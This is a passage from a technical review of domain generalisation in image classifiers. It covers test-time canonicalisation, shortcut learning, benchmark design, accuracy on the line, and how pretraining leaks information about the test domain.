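| Undoing, scored by the classifier's own confidence | 82.6% | 89.8% |
| Undoing, scored by a generative model of digits | 97.0% | 97.4% |
| Networks with built-in invariance | 95.1% | 95.7% |

With the better score, undoing the transformations was slightly more accurate than using networks designed for them. Kim and colleagues took the last row from an earlier paper and used a random subset of its test images, so differences of one or two percentage points may not be meaningful. The choice of score mattered far more, and with affine transformations, switching from the classifier's confidence to the generative model raised accuracy by 14 percentage points.

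*Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* reports a comparison less favourable to undoing the transformation. Its search method needs no retraining and usually scores an image by how far its classifier features are from those of stored training examples. On three-dimensional models of objects, a network with built-in invariance scored 87.8% whether or not the objects were rotated, while the search scored 60.6% on the originals and 59.6% on the rotated versions. However, the search raised a standard classifier's accuracy from 48.0% to 60.7% on photographed objects that had been rotated and placed on new backgrounds.

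A search can also damage images that need no correction. If it transforms every input, it will sometimes turn an upright object the wrong way. In the same work, this reduced accuracy on untransformed images to well below that of the classifier alone. The remedy was to transform an image only if its score was above a threshold, and to keep the result only if the score improved. This restored most of the lost accuracy but left some transformed images uncorrected.

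Invariance does not guarantee the right answer either. If an upside-down 6 looks like a typical 9, a search may leave it unrotated, so the method can give the same wrong answer at every angle.

Most of these methods also need to know which kinds of transformation to try. In *Distribution Shift Inversion for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, Yu, Liu and colleagues avoid this by adding noise to a test image and rebuilding it with a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into realistic images. They trained the model only on the training domains, so the rebuilt image takes on a familiar style. More noise removes more of the unfamiliar style but also more of the object, so the method starts with a little and adds more only while the classifier remains unsure. Accuracy rose by only about 2.3% on average.

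### Telling a skill from a shortcut

Undoing is a shortcut if the inverse is tied to the training list or to particular classes. It is a skill if the inverse carries over to new objects, combinations or settings. Let $R_e$ be the inverse that a network has learned for the transformation $T_e$. Researchers can check for three kinds of transfer:

- **New objects:** $R_e(T_e(v))\approx v$ for an object $v$ from a class that was absent from training.
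- **New combinations:** $R_e(R_{e'}(T_{e'}(T_e(u))))\approx u$, when the network trained on each transformation only by itself.
- **New settings:** the network finds a suitable inverse for an angle, shift or strength that it did not train on.

If the undoing happens in the network's features, the same checks apply to the features of the restored and original images.

A method can pass one check without passing the others. The competing experts work on new characters and, in a few examples, in combination. None of them can undo a 2-pixel shift, because each moves an image by 4 pixels. Dinh and Deny's network handles new angles and combined shifts, but they tested it only on digits. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* compares its own method with canonicalisers trained on small sets of photographs. These canonicalisers did well on those datasets, but on ImageNet,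 a much larger collection, they were up to 11 percentage points less accurate than a method that had no such training.

How much transfer a system needs depends on its use. If a document scanner can only produce pages in four orientations, four stored inverses that work on any page are enough. Photographs from a hand-held phone can be at any angle, so for them the same four inverses would be a shortcut.

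## How should a domain-shift benchmark be built and its scores read?

Benchmark designers can remove many of these shortcuts in advance, though each precaution has a drawback. Even a careful design leaves more than one explanation for a good score, so the trained network needs control tests too.

### Choosing the images and transformations

The first decision is whether domains may share base images. Ghifary and colleagues used the same digits at every angle, so a network tested at 45 degrees had trained on every test digit at the five other angles. It could score well partly by remembering individual digits. Their companion sets of photographed objects had the same weakness on a smaller scale, because every view showed the same 80 objects.

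A benchmark should split its base images into training and test sets before transforming them, so that no digit image contributes to both. DomainBed's version of Rotated MNIST shows each digit image at only one angle. This prevents models from using their memory of training images at test time, but it also removes the matched views of the same image that paired losses need. A benchmark can instead keep matched views within the training set and reserve separate images for testing. Researchers can estimate how much memory contributes by testing the held-out angle once with training images and once with new ones, then taking the difference in accuracy.

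Another choice is whether to vary the transformation within a domain, for example by drawing a new rotation angle between 20 and 40 degrees for each image. This makes a short list of stored inverse rotations less effective as a shortcut. But it also makes domains less distinct, and a domain's accuracy no longer corresponds to a single known angle. Researchers can solve the second problem by saving each image's angle and plotting accuracy against it.

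Random variation does not remove a shortcut if it still reveals the label. In *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Hidayat places MNIST digits on CIFAR-10 photographs and gives each digit class its own set of $N$ backgrounds. A larger $N$ gives a network more backgrounds to memorise, but the background still identifies the class in every training image.

A benchmark should also hold out whole kinds of transformation if it is meant to support claims about general robustness. A network that handles an unfamiliar rotation angle may still fail on blur, as the experiments on transfer between transformations showed. But failure on blur is weak evidence of a shortcut, because a network with perfect invariance to rotation could also fail on it. Benchmarks should therefore report scores for new settings of a familiar transformation and scores for new kinds of transformation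 in separate columns.

### Choosing the test domains

Testing each trained network on several hidden domains makes one lucky result less important. Researchers who choose a method's settings by looking at test accuracy can fit those settings to the test domain, a problem that Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*. Using several hidden domains also limits this problem, because it is harder to find settings that suit two or three of them at once.

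Yu and colleagues trained networks on three domains of a dataset and tested them on the other three. They compared settings chosen by test accuracy with settings chosen by accuracy on held-back training-domain images. The difference in test accuracy estimates how much the researchers gain by looking, here in percentage points:

| Dataset and test domains | Chosen on one test domain | On two | On three |
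|---|---:|---:|---:|
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim light | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| DomainNet: doodles, photographs, sketches | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet: clip art, infographics, paintings | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The gains are small, but so are many of the differences between competing methods. Holding out more domains leaves fewer for training, which can limit what a network learns. *NICO++* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual practice of holding out one domain at a time as a compromise forced by datasets with only four or six domains. There is less need for this compromise in a benchmark with artificial transformations, because its maker can create more domains.

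If the benchmark contains label codes, the test has to randomize or reverse them. A network that relies on the codes falls to chance when they are random and below chance when they are reversed. Below-chance accuracy is stronger evidence of reliance, because a network can also score at chance when it can't tell the classes apart, whereas a score of 5% on two equally common classes means that it is consistently following a misleading cue. However, complete reversals are rare outside artificial tests. Reporting accuracy with matching, random and reversed codes is therefore more informative than reporting only one of them.

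The reversed domain also has to stay out of training. When Salaudeen and Koyejo added another domain to Colored MNIST in which colour usually matches the label, accuracy on the reversed domain remained far below accuracy on the others. The gap became much smaller when they added a second reversed domain instead. This made the test easier because the network could learn from the training data that colour was unreliable.

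### Choosing the settings without the test domain

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a domain-generalisation method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. The rule should not use the test domain, but a rule that uses validation images from the training domains can favour networks that rely on domain-specific shortcuts, which the benchmark is meant to expose. This happens on the spiral dataset.

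In *OoD-Bench*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2022) say that validating on the training domains may be improper when misleading correlations dominate, so they chose settings on the test domain for Colored MNIST and a set of celebrity faces. Their scores on these two datasets show what a method can reach when tuned on the test domain, which may be well above what a user without test-domain data could expect.

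A better compromise is a separate validation domain with its own transformation. This leaves one fewer domain for training or testing, and it helps only if relying on the shortcut lowers the validation score as well as the test score. In Colored MNIST, if colour matched 80% of the labels in the validation domain, a model that used colour would still score higher than one that used shape, which matches only 75%. Researchers should also fix the range of settings they will search beforehand and publish it, because earlier test results can influence that range, as Yu and colleagues point out.

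### Control tests for a trained network

Even with these precautions, researchers need to find out what a successful network is doing. Five controls help to separate undoing, reading label codes and true invariance:

| Control | Network that undoes the training transformations | Network that reads label codes | Invariant network |
|---|---|---|---|
| New objects, old transformations, no codes | High if the inverses work on any object; lower if they depend on the training classes | Near chance | High |
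| Old objects, new transformations, no codes | Falls as the new setting moves away from the stored ones | Near chance | High within the range of its invariance |
| Familiar codes swapped between classes | Unchanged | Far below chance | Unchanged |
| Shape removed, code left in place | Chance | High | Chance |
| Probe that predicts the domain from the final features | Near chance on training domains; unseen domain stands out | Can be near chance on training domains; unseen domain usually stands out | Near chance, including the unseen domain |

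The table describes pure cases. A network that uses both shape and colour will give results between those in the columns, and one that undoes rotations by a general rule will pass the same tests as an invariant network.

The network has no output for new classes, so testing them takes an extra step. Researchers can freeze its features, fit a new final layer on untransformed examples of the new classes, and then test on transformed ones. This checks whether, for example, the features of a rotated object match those of the upright one. The test is fair for networks that keep general information about shape, but some invariant networks may do poorly because they have discarded details that only the new classes need.

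Swapping codes works best if the researchers also count which wrong answers the network gives. If a 3 carries the colour that 7s had in training, an answer of "seven" is evidence that the network used the colour, while "eight" is more likely to be an ordinary mistake. Hidayat uses a similar count for backgrounds, and tests shuffled familiar backgrounds separately from new ones. New backgrounds can't mislead the network towards a particular class in the same way, so accuracy may differ between the two tests.

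Researchers can remove shape by replacing the digit with a plain patch of the same colour or scrambling its pixels. If a network still predicts the intended class far more often than chance, the code alone is enough to predict it. Accuracy near chance doesn't show that the network ignores the code in normal images, because the altered image may be so unfamiliar that the network stops using a code it normally relies on.

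The probe needs the most care. It must include the unseen domain, because undoing the transformations makes features match across the training domains by design. It should also compare images of the same class. Galstyan and colleagues define a version of their measure that does this by fitting the best domain classifier separately for each class and averaging the accuracies. They prove that, when classes are equally common, this version is at least as large as the one that ignores class, so a single probe can miss differences that separate probes find. Scores for different sets of domains are not directly comparable, so a rise after adding the unseen domain is only a hint that its features differ. As with the earlier probes of pretrained networks, a high score does not mean that the final layer uses the domain information.

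### Measuring two kinds of shift

It helps to know what kind of shift a benchmark contains before comparing methods on it. Ye and colleagues distinguish diversity shift, in which the test data contains feature values absent from training, from correlation shift, in which feature values seen in training relate differently to the label.

Let $z$ be a feature that does not determine the label, such as the angle or colour. Let $p$ and $q$ be the distributions in training and testing. Let $S$ contain the values of $z$ that occur in only one of them, and $T$ those that occur in both. The two measures are

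$$D_{\text{div}}=\frac12\int_S|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz,$$

$$D_{\text{cor}}=\frac12\int_T\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\sum_y|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz.$$

Both lie between 0 and 1. The square root gives little weight to values that hardly ever occur in one of the two distributions. For simple benchmarks with equally common classes, the definitions give these values if $z$ is exactly the angle or the code:

| Change between training and testing | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
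|---|---:|---:|
| A new rotation angle | 1 | 0 |
| New label codes | 1 | 0 |
| Familiar codes swapped between two classes | 0 | 1 |
| Colored MNIST, from 85% matching colours to 10% | 0 | 0.75 |

The second row shows how the labels can mislead. Its benchmark counts as pure diversity shift, even though a network may fail on new codes because it learned to read the old ones. The measures describe how the data change, so the controls are still needed to find out why a network fails.

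For real images, nobody has a list of the relevant features, so Ye and colleagues train a network to tell training data from test data, given both the image and its label. They take its internal features as $z$, estimate how common different values of $z$ are in the training and test data, and approximate the two integrals. Most existing datasets have mainly one kind of shift. For example, PACS has mainly diversity shift, while Colored MNIST has mainly correlation shift.

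A method's ranking can depend on whether the benchmark tests diversity shift or correlation shift. Ye and colleagues compared 15 methods with ERM, adding a point for each dataset on which a method clearly beat ERM and subtracting one for each on which it clearly lost. No method had a positive total on both groups of datasets. MMD, which matches feature distributions, scored +2 on the diversity group and −1 on the correlation group. VREx, which penalises differences in loss between domains, scored −1 and +1. A claim that a method "improves generalisation" therefore needs results for both kinds of shift.

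### Why accuracy on the line can be a bad sign

Suppose researchers train many models and plot each one's accuracy on familiar domains against its accuracy on the test domain. On many benchmarks, the points lie close to a rising line. This is accuracy on the line. A 2021 paper by Miller and colleagues expresses it as

$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}})-a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{test}})\right|\le\epsilon$$

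for all the models, with a positive slope $a$ and a small $\epsilon$. The function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, stretches differences near 0% and 100%. A step from 98% to 99% counts about as much as a step from 50% to 61%.

A rising line means that models with higher accuracy in the training domains also have higher accuracy in the test domain. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that this disqualifies a benchmark as a test of robustness to spurious correlations, which are associations, such as that between colour and label, that may not hold in new conditions. If the benchmark penalised the use of these correlations, models that gained accuracy from them in training would lose accuracy in the test.

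Their condition concerns how the misleading feature changes. A related workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, explains that the feature's correlation with the label must reverse, or its signal must become weak enough relative to the noise. The ICLR 2026 version of *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* gives necessary and sufficient conditions and concludes that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold.

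Colored MNIST makes the idea easy to calculate. Suppose a model answers by colour on a random share $k$ of images and by shape on the rest. Shape is right 75% of the time, and colour 85% of the time in training and a share $c$ of the time in the test, so

$$\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}}=0.75+0.10k,\qquad \text{acc}_{\text{test}}=0.75+(c-0.75)k.$$

| Share answered by colour | Familiar domains | Test, colour right 80% | Test, colour right 50% | Test, colour right 10% |
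|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 50% | 80.0% | 77.5% | 62.5% | 42.5% |
| 100% | 85.0% | 80.0% | 50.0% | 10.0% |

In the 80% test, colour is less reliable than in training, but the model that uses only colour still scores highest. The benchmark therefore favours the shortcut even though it includes a spurious correlation and a shift. In this simple case, relying on colour becomes a disadvantage once colour is less reliable than shape, which is 75% reliable. Completely reversing the colour correlation makes the effect much clearer but isn't necessary.

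Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading datasets and found that most show accuracy on the line. They identified only a few as well specified. Colored MNIST meets the condition when the hidden domain reverses the colours, but not when the hidden domain is the one with 80% matching colours. Waterbirds, an artificial dataset of birds pictured on land and water backgrounds, also reverses its misleading correlation between training and testing. For natural data, they suggest looking for events that change the usual associations, such as a pandemic.

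Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that many X-rays of collapsed lungs contained a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube can score well on a test set full of treated patients and still miss collapsed lungs in patients who have not yet had treatment. A test set of untreated patients would reveal this failure. Stanford HAI also reports the researchers' warning against averaging scores over datasets, since high scores on several tests where the shortcut works can hide a low score on one well-designed test.

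Rotated MNIST scores need to be read differently because the dataset has no spurious correlation to reverse. On the plot, a network that undoes the training rotations and one that is invariant to rotation would have the same horizontal position but different heights. A falling line is a useful sign of harmful correlations, but shortcuts can show up in other ways.

### When the average hides a failure

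As models improve on familiar data, their accuracy on a whole test set can rise while their accuracy on some of its images falls. Suppose model B is better than model A on familiar data. On three quarters of the test images, A scores 70% and B scores 85%. On the remaining quarter, A scores 60% and B scores 40%. B still scores higher overall, at 73.75% compared with 67.5% for A.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such images. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, using many architectures and settings, and recorded which test images each model classified correctly. Let $s_j$ be 1 if image $j$ belongs to the subset and 0 otherwise. For a chosen subset size $K$, their method, OODSelect, looks for

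$$\min_{s}\ \operatorname{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}},\text{acc}_{\text{test}}(s)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_js_j=K.$$

There are too many subsets to try one by one, so the researchers let each $s_j$ take any value between 0 and 1, add a penalty for missing the required size, and improve the values step by step. They select the images with one group of models and use a different group to calculate the final correlation, so a subset that only fits the quirks of the first group should not pass.

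For each dataset, they looked for the largest subset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower:

| Dataset | Test images | Images in the subset | Share of the test set |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments (text) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (photographs) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
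| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS (sketches) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the full set of chest X-rays, the correlation between accuracy on familiar data and test accuracy was 0.86, but on a selected subset of 55,000 images it was −0.60. On Terra Incognita, the correlation was 0.89 overall and −0.77 on a subset of 1,000 images. On PACS, it was 0.81 overall and negative on only a small part of the data. The CivilComments numbers refer to online comments rather than images.

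The researchers chose images to produce a negative correlation, so the search itself could have created the result. But randomly chosen subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the most frequently misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the pattern. The conclusion also held when the researchers selected images with some architecture families and checked them with others, although the strength of the correlation changed.

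The cause of the negative correlation is less certain than the correlation itself. Wrongly labelled images could also produce it, because better models would give the recorded label less often. The check on frequently misclassified images is evidence against this as a general explanation, but mislabelling may still have some influence in the smaller datasets. In the X-ray subset, 68% of images carried a label for a pleural condition, which affects the lining around the lungs, compared with 61% in the full test set. This difference suggests where doctors could look for the misleading cue, but it doesn't identify the cue.

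### Are harmful correlations rare in practice?

Better models nearly always do better on shifted data too, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Many researchers have concluded from it that spurious correlations that help in training and hurt elsewhere must be uncommon. On this view, a correlation that still helps on average in a new domain isn't spurious there. A large study by Wenzel and colleagues found no trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

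Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) reply in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that earlier studies often compared the wrong models. They took ten networks trained on the Camelyon17 tissue images and repeatedly retrained each network's final layer, varying the random seed and training length. For most of the ten networks, the retrained versions that were more accurate at familiar hospitals tended to be less accurate at the new one. The pattern became clearer when they added models trained to rely on different features from each other.

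Teney and colleagues then plotted the ordinary models from all ten groups together, keeping only those trained longest. The falling pattern disappeared, leaving an almost vertical line. They also found inverse patterns on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds and a collection of research abstracts from different periods.

The colour calculation suggests how such patterns can disappear. Suppose colour gives the right answer for 50% of test images. Model A reads shape with 60% accuracy and uses colour for a fifth of its answers, while model B reads shape with 74% accuracy and uses colour for two fifths. B scores higher than A on both familiar images (78.4% to 65.0%) and test images (64.4% to 58.0%), but it would score 69.2% on the test images if it used colour for only a fifth of its answers. Test accuracy can therefore rise with accuracy on familiar images across models of different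 quality, even when a shortcut lowers the test accuracy of each one.

The optimistic reading remains sensible for someone choosing a model who expects the same mixture of cases as in the test set. The model with the highest average score will have the best average accuracy there, whatever cues it uses. But average accuracy is a poor guide for someone responsible for patients in a subset where models with higher average accuracy make more mistakes. Finding these subsets also doesn't show how common harmful correlations are in the world, because researchers have examined a limited collection of datasets already used to study distribution shift.

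### What pretraining changes

The tests above assume that the network has not been trained on data from the hidden domain. Pretraining on photographs or web images may have included such data. If so, the network's score on a "new" transformation partly reflects its pretraining.

Yu and colleagues looked for this by taking a network pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photographs and training it in two ways. Linear probing changes only the final layer, so it relies heavily on the pretrained features. Fine-tuning changes the whole network and learns more from the benchmark's training domains.

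| Hidden domain in PACS | Linear probing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Photographs | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| Art paintings | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| Cartoons | 53.8% | 80.4% |
| Sketches | 45.9% | 77.1% |

When photographs were the hidden domain, fine-tuning on the other styles brought no benefit over linear probing. On OfficeHome, a dataset of everyday objects in four styles, linear probing was more accurate on average, at 67.9% against 65.5% for fine-tuning. Its advantage was usually larger for domains closer to ImageNet. Yu and colleagues interpret this as leakage of information about the test domain. They also discuss another possible contributor, that fine-tuning damages good pretrained features.

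They recommend training from scratch or using self-supervised pretraining, which learns from images without class labels. With one self-supervised method, fine-tuning on OfficeHome beat linear probing by 57.3% to 43.4%. Self-supervised pretraining also ranked methods more like training from scratch did, with rank correlations of 0.58 and 0.60 for two self-supervised networks, compared with 0.26 for ordinary pretraining. Individual changes in rank deserve less attention, since the methods in fifth to ninth place on one of the new leaderboards were within 0.7 percentage points of each other.

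Self-supervised pretraining can expose a model to the transformation that a benchmark holds out. SimCLR, for example, blurs images during pretraining, so a benchmark that holds out blur would test the model on a familiar transformation. Training from scratch avoids this problem and is easy for small digit images. For large pretrained models, researchers should at least measure performance on the held-out transformation before any training on the benchmark. They can also choose an unusual transformation that is less likely to occur in web images, such as a fixed random reassignment of brightness levels.

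Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, divide the test images instead. Before fine-tuning, they measure how closely CLIP's features for each image match its text features for the correct class name. They discard images with extreme scores, which often came from wrong labels or text in the image, then treat close matches as well learned in pretraining and the rest as poorly learned.

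| Training method | Well-learned images | Poorly learned images |
|---|---:|---:|
| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CLIPood, designed to preserve pretrained knowledge | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Reference model that also trains on the test domain | 91.0% | 75.8% |

The poorly learned images are harder even for the reference model, so not all of CLIPood's 27.6-point drop comes from weak generalisation. But the gap between CLIPood and the reference model also grows, from 6.3 to 18.7 points. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly rely on pretrained features, although CLIPood still beats ERM by about ten points on the poorly learned images.

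The domains themselves may also be too similar to challenge such models. In *Domain Generalization In-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how unfamiliar each benchmark domain looks to a network trained on another, and found that domains from the same benchmark clustered together. They therefore fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets, and it performed worse on the more unfamiliar ones. Their measure of unfamiliarity combined images and class names. The image part alone had almost no correlation with performance (−0.10, compared with −0.76 for the combination), so the measure may be of little use for a benchmark that changes only the images.

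Son and colleagues also tried to make CLIP forget DomainNet. They trained it to give DomainNet images the same features as random noise while it continued to learn from other captioned pictures. Accuracy fell from 57.9% to 45.5% on sketches and from 12.1% to 0.3% on doodles. Accuracy on ImageNet fell too, from 54.2% to 48.8%. This is a useful stress test, but a model with partly erased knowledge is not the same as one that never had it.

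### Using natural shifts as well

Artificial transformations let researchers control the shift, but success on them may not carry over to natural shifts. WILDS collects ten datasets with natural shifts, including satellite images and tissue samples from different hospitals. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), large performance gaps remain on WILDS even for methods that do very well on synthetic tasks.

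NICO++ offers more control over natural photographs. It covers 80 kinds of object in ten shared settings, such as grass, water and dim light, plus ten more settings for each kind. Zhang and colleagues searched the web for more than 32,000 combinations, such as a dog sitting on grass. They downloaded over a million images and kept about 232,400 whose labels two people agreed on.

Zhang and colleagues judge a benchmark by two quantities. Covariate shift measures how much the images differ between domains, and concept shift measures how often the domains' labelling rules disagree about the same image. They prove a bound of the form

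$$\text{err}_{\text{test}}\le\text{err}_{\text{train}}+M_{\text{covariate}}+M_{\text{concept}}.$$

"NICO++: Towards Better Benchmarking for Domain Generalization" recommends a large covariate term, so that the test is demanding, and a small concept term, so that a solution exists. In the paper's measurements, NICO++ has the largest covariate term and the smallest concept term of the datasets compared.

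This can conflict with the advice to reverse misleading correlations. Suppose one domain shows cows on grass and camels on sand, and another swaps the backgrounds. The background doesn't change the correct label, so the true concept shift is zero. But Zhang and colleagues estimate each domain's labelling rule with a model trained on that domain. If both models learn to classify by background, they will disagree about almost every image, and a good test for shortcuts will appear to have a large concept shift.

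A natural benchmark supplies the image $x=T_e(u)$, but usually neither the base image $u$ nor the transformation $T_e$. So researchers can't place the same dog on grass and in water, reverse the change exactly, or apply a transformation that goes a known distance beyond the training range. They also can't be sure that the image contains enough information for a perfect answer. In Camelyon17, for example, hospital names identify where a tissue sample came from, but they don't show which visual cue a model should ignore.

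Generated images are a middle option. Yu and colleagues point to Spawrious, a dataset made entirely with an image generator, as a cheaper way to create many domains. A researcher can request the same dog breed in different surroundings and choose which combinations appear in training. But the generator may also change the dog's pose or the lighting, so the requested change may be only part of the actual transformation.
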